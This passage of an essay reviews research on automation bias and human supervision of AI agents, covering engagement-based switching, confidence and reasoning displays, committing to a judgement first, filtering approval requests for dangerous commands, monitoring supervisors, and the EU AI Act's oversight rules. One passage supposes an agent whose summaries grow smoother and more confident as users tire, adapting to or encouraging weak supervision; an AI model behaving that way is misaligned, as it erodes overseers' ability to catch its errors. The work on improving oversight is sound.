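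In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues asked whether better timing of the switches between manual and automatic control would help. They recorded participants' brain waves and calculated an index of engagement from the ratio of fast waves to slower ones, updated every two seconds. For half of the 40 students, this index determined when the tracking task switched. Each of the others got the same schedule of switches as one of these students, regardless of their own brain waves.

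The students whose own brain waves controlled the switching did not perform measurably better. Those who scored high on a complacency questionnaire were more aware of the situation when the system followed their brain waves, but that result is for one subgroup. The experiment doesn't contradict the 1996 finding, because both groups had the same switches between manual and automatic control, so it tested the timing of manual work, not whether manual work helps. The students also took over the tracking task, not the one they were meant to monitor.

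In a second experiment, participants could press a button to automate the tracking for ten seconds. They managed the fuel task worse and reported a higher workload than people who got automation on the same schedule without the button, because they also had to decide when to use it. This is a reason not to have supervisors schedule their own periods of manual work while they are busy.

For people who supervise AI agents, Mitchell and colleagues suggest regular work without AI and rotation between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. These proposals are the closest to something researchers have tested. But watching engine gauges for ten minutes is very different from programming for a morning, and the 1996 experiment measured attention for at most 45 minutes afterwards, so it can't show whether manual work preserves a skill over years.

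### Showing where to look

A supervisor with time for only a few checks might be better able to pick the outputs most likely to be wrong if she had a reliability figure for each one, rather than a fixed figure for the whole system. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested this with pilots who used a decision aid while flying a simulator through icing conditions. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence updated from moment to moment had fewer stalls caused by ice than pilots who knew only its overall reliability.

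Displaying an aid's confidence works only if the confidence figure tends to fall when the aid is wrong. A language model whose stated confidence is usually right but stays high for its worst errors could be especially dangerous, because its supervisor would have learned to rely on that figure.

Another approach is to show how the system reached its answer. In the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, some participants could see which hazards the aid had considered and how much it had added or subtracted for each. Across the better and worse aids, these participants correctly accepted its advice and judged its information in 94% of cases, compared with 88% for participants who saw less. Their correct decisions took an average of 13.5 seconds rather than 18, and they found the work less demanding.

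However, people using the 90% reliable aid rejected only 65% of its wrong recommendations when they could see its working and 67% when they couldn't. With the less reliable aid, people who could see the working rejected 76%.

It looks as if the display made checking easier and people responded by working faster. Gegoff and colleagues can't rule out that participants studied the extra information but didn't understand it, and they suggest recording eye movements to find out. Either way, an employer who installed such a display to catch rare errors would have got faster work instead. That may still be useful, and it could free time for scheduled checks.

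Written explanations also carry risks. Mitchell and colleagues warn that explanations can increase inappropriate trust, may be wrong, and can anchor the reader to an answer before she forms her own view. How much an explanation should reassure her depends on how often she finds explanations of wrong answers convincing. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are wrong, and she is convinced by 90% of its explanations for right answers and 80% of those for wrong ones. A convincing explanation should then lower her estimate of the chance of error only from 5% to about 4.5%. If it leaves her certain, she would have been better off without it. A failed test is stronger evidence, because correct code seldom fails one.

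### Deciding before seeing the answer

Mitchell and colleagues propose that supervisors record their own judgement before seeing the machine's, so that they can't rely on the machine's answer. This also leaves a record for later analysis. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this idea in 2021, along with designs that made people wait for an AI's suggestion or ask for it. With these designs, people followed wrong suggestions less often than when the AI simply gave a suggestion with an explanation. But they tended to dislike the designs that worked, which gives companies that sell AI products a reason not to offer them.

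One drawback is that the supervisor has to do the whole task herself. Another arises when the machine is better at it than she is. Suppose she judges 1,000 yes-or-no cases with 90% accuracy, the machine has 99% accuracy, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 108 cases, and she is wrong in 99 of them, while the machine is wrong in nine.

This makes most of the machine's errors easier to find, because nine of the ten are now among the 108 cases where she and the machine disagree, instead of spread across all 1,000. But the machine is right in eleven of every twelve disagreements. She will soon be tempted to accept its answer without checking, and on the odds alone she would be right to. Committing to an answer helps only if she then rechecks the evidence when the machine disagrees.

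For most jobs, it would make sense to use this method on a sample of cases, or where an error would be serious. A programmer supervising an agent probably can't use it literally, because she would have to write a whole feature herself to compare it with the agent's version. She could instead write down in advance a few results that the finished program must produce. This would take minutes and give her evidence that didn't come from the agent. However, it would commit her to much less than a full judgement would, and its effect on supervision is untested.

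Mitchell and colleagues also suggest asking supervisors questions at high-stakes moments, such as what assumption an approval rests on. Keeping these questions rare is important because they would probably be as ineffective as Skitka's "Verify" prompt if they appeared with every request.

### Asking for fewer approvals

Most of these measures require more work from the supervisor. An alternative is to ask her to review fewer things, in the hope that she will check them properly. Mitchell and colleagues propose specifying in advance what an agent may do without approval, so that approval requests cover only decisions that need human judgement. For consequential actions, the agent would have to stop until somebody explicitly verified the next step.

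Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands gives an idea of what this could achieve. Refusals fell from about 17% to about 5%, and a generous assumption is that the number of earlier requests caused the whole fall. On that assumption, software that sent a supervisor only the risky-looking commands would stop more dangerous ones than asking about everything, if it recognised more than about 30% of them. The supervisor would refuse about 17% of the dangerous commands the software passed on, and 17% of 30% is roughly 5%.

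The software could easily meet that standard. But even if it recognised every dangerous command, supervisors who refuse 17% of them would still approve the other 83%. Unless receiving fewer requests made supervisors much more attentive than the testers were at the start of their sessions, something else would have to stop those commands.

Sorting also makes dangerous commands more common among the requests a supervisor reviews. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and the software sends her 1% of all commands, including 80% of the dangerous ones, then roughly one request in 12 concerns a dangerous command. Software that blocks dangerous commands before they reach her leaves fewer failures to catch, but it makes the remaining ones rarer among the harmless requests. A company that uses automated checks to stop bad actions would benefit from also using them to remove safe ones from her queue.

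It is reasonable to sort an agent's actions by how easily someone could reverse them. A supervisor can review an edited file an hour later and restore the old version if it still exists, but she can't take back a payment or a message to a customer. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the agent finish a logical unit of work and then present all its changes together, which would let her judge related actions as a whole. This suits reversible work, but not an action that does immediate damage or a small edit that an irreversible step relies on before anyone has reviewed the edit.

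The sorting doesn't need to be perfect, but its mistakes would be hard to see. If the software classifies a dangerous command as routine, it sends no request, so nothing prompts the supervisor to check the command. Someone would have to inspect a random sample of all actions from time to time, including those classified as routine.

### Monitoring the supervisor

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that employers watch for signs that supervision is getting worse, such as reviews becoming shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or people disagreeing with the agent less often as a shift goes on. They add a proposal of their own, to record whether a supervisor asks for more information when the stakes rise.

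Each of these signs can have a cause other than complacency. People read familiar material faster, disagree less with an agent that has improved, and ask fewer questions once they know the answers. Planting errors would help distinguish these causes from complacency. If reviews become shorter and the supervisor still catches as many planted errors, she has probably become quicker, but a falling catch rate suggests she has stopped reading.

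The other new proposal is to monitor the agent's style for changes. If its summaries become smoother and more confident as its users tire, it may be adapting to weak supervision or encouraging it. Checking for this feared feedback loop would require a reliable measure of users' tiredness.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and an employer could use the data to judge performance. They also note that a measure tends to lose its value once people aim for it. If reviewers know that short reviews count against them, they can leave the window open while they do something else.

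### What the law asks of supervisors

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes certain uses in employment and education. According to Mitchell and colleagues, overseers must be able to monitor for anomalies, interpret outputs, and intervene in, reverse, override or disregard what the system does. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias.

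These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed the obligations for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

Laws rarely name a psychological bias, and doing so at least obliges companies to think about it. The cheapest response would be to tell people about automation bias in a manual or training course. Skitka's detailed briefing was similar, but the people who received it still followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions (43%) and missed as many unannounced events as everyone else. Bahner and colleagues warned some students without giving them practice with missed faults, and most of those students missed the first silent failure.

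*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The experiments support this if "prevent" means eliminate, but awareness may still help. Skitka's briefing took only a few minutes and probably reduced commission errors somewhat. It is unlikely to work when the system fails silently, because nothing then reminds the supervisor of what she learned.

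A longer course might do more than a briefing, particularly if it included several kinds of real failure. Awareness could also help indirectly, because a manager who knows about automation bias can limit the number of approvals, plant test errors and schedule manual work. These measures don't require the supervisor to remember anything at the critical moment.

Mitchell and colleagues complain that governance frameworks contain little about whether overseers can realistically meet such requirements at each decision. An employer such as a hospital could test this by planting 20 wrong results in a month of its technicians' work, counting how many they catch, and removing them all before they reach a patient. It would learn more about its oversight from that count than from a signed statement that everyone has read about automation bias.
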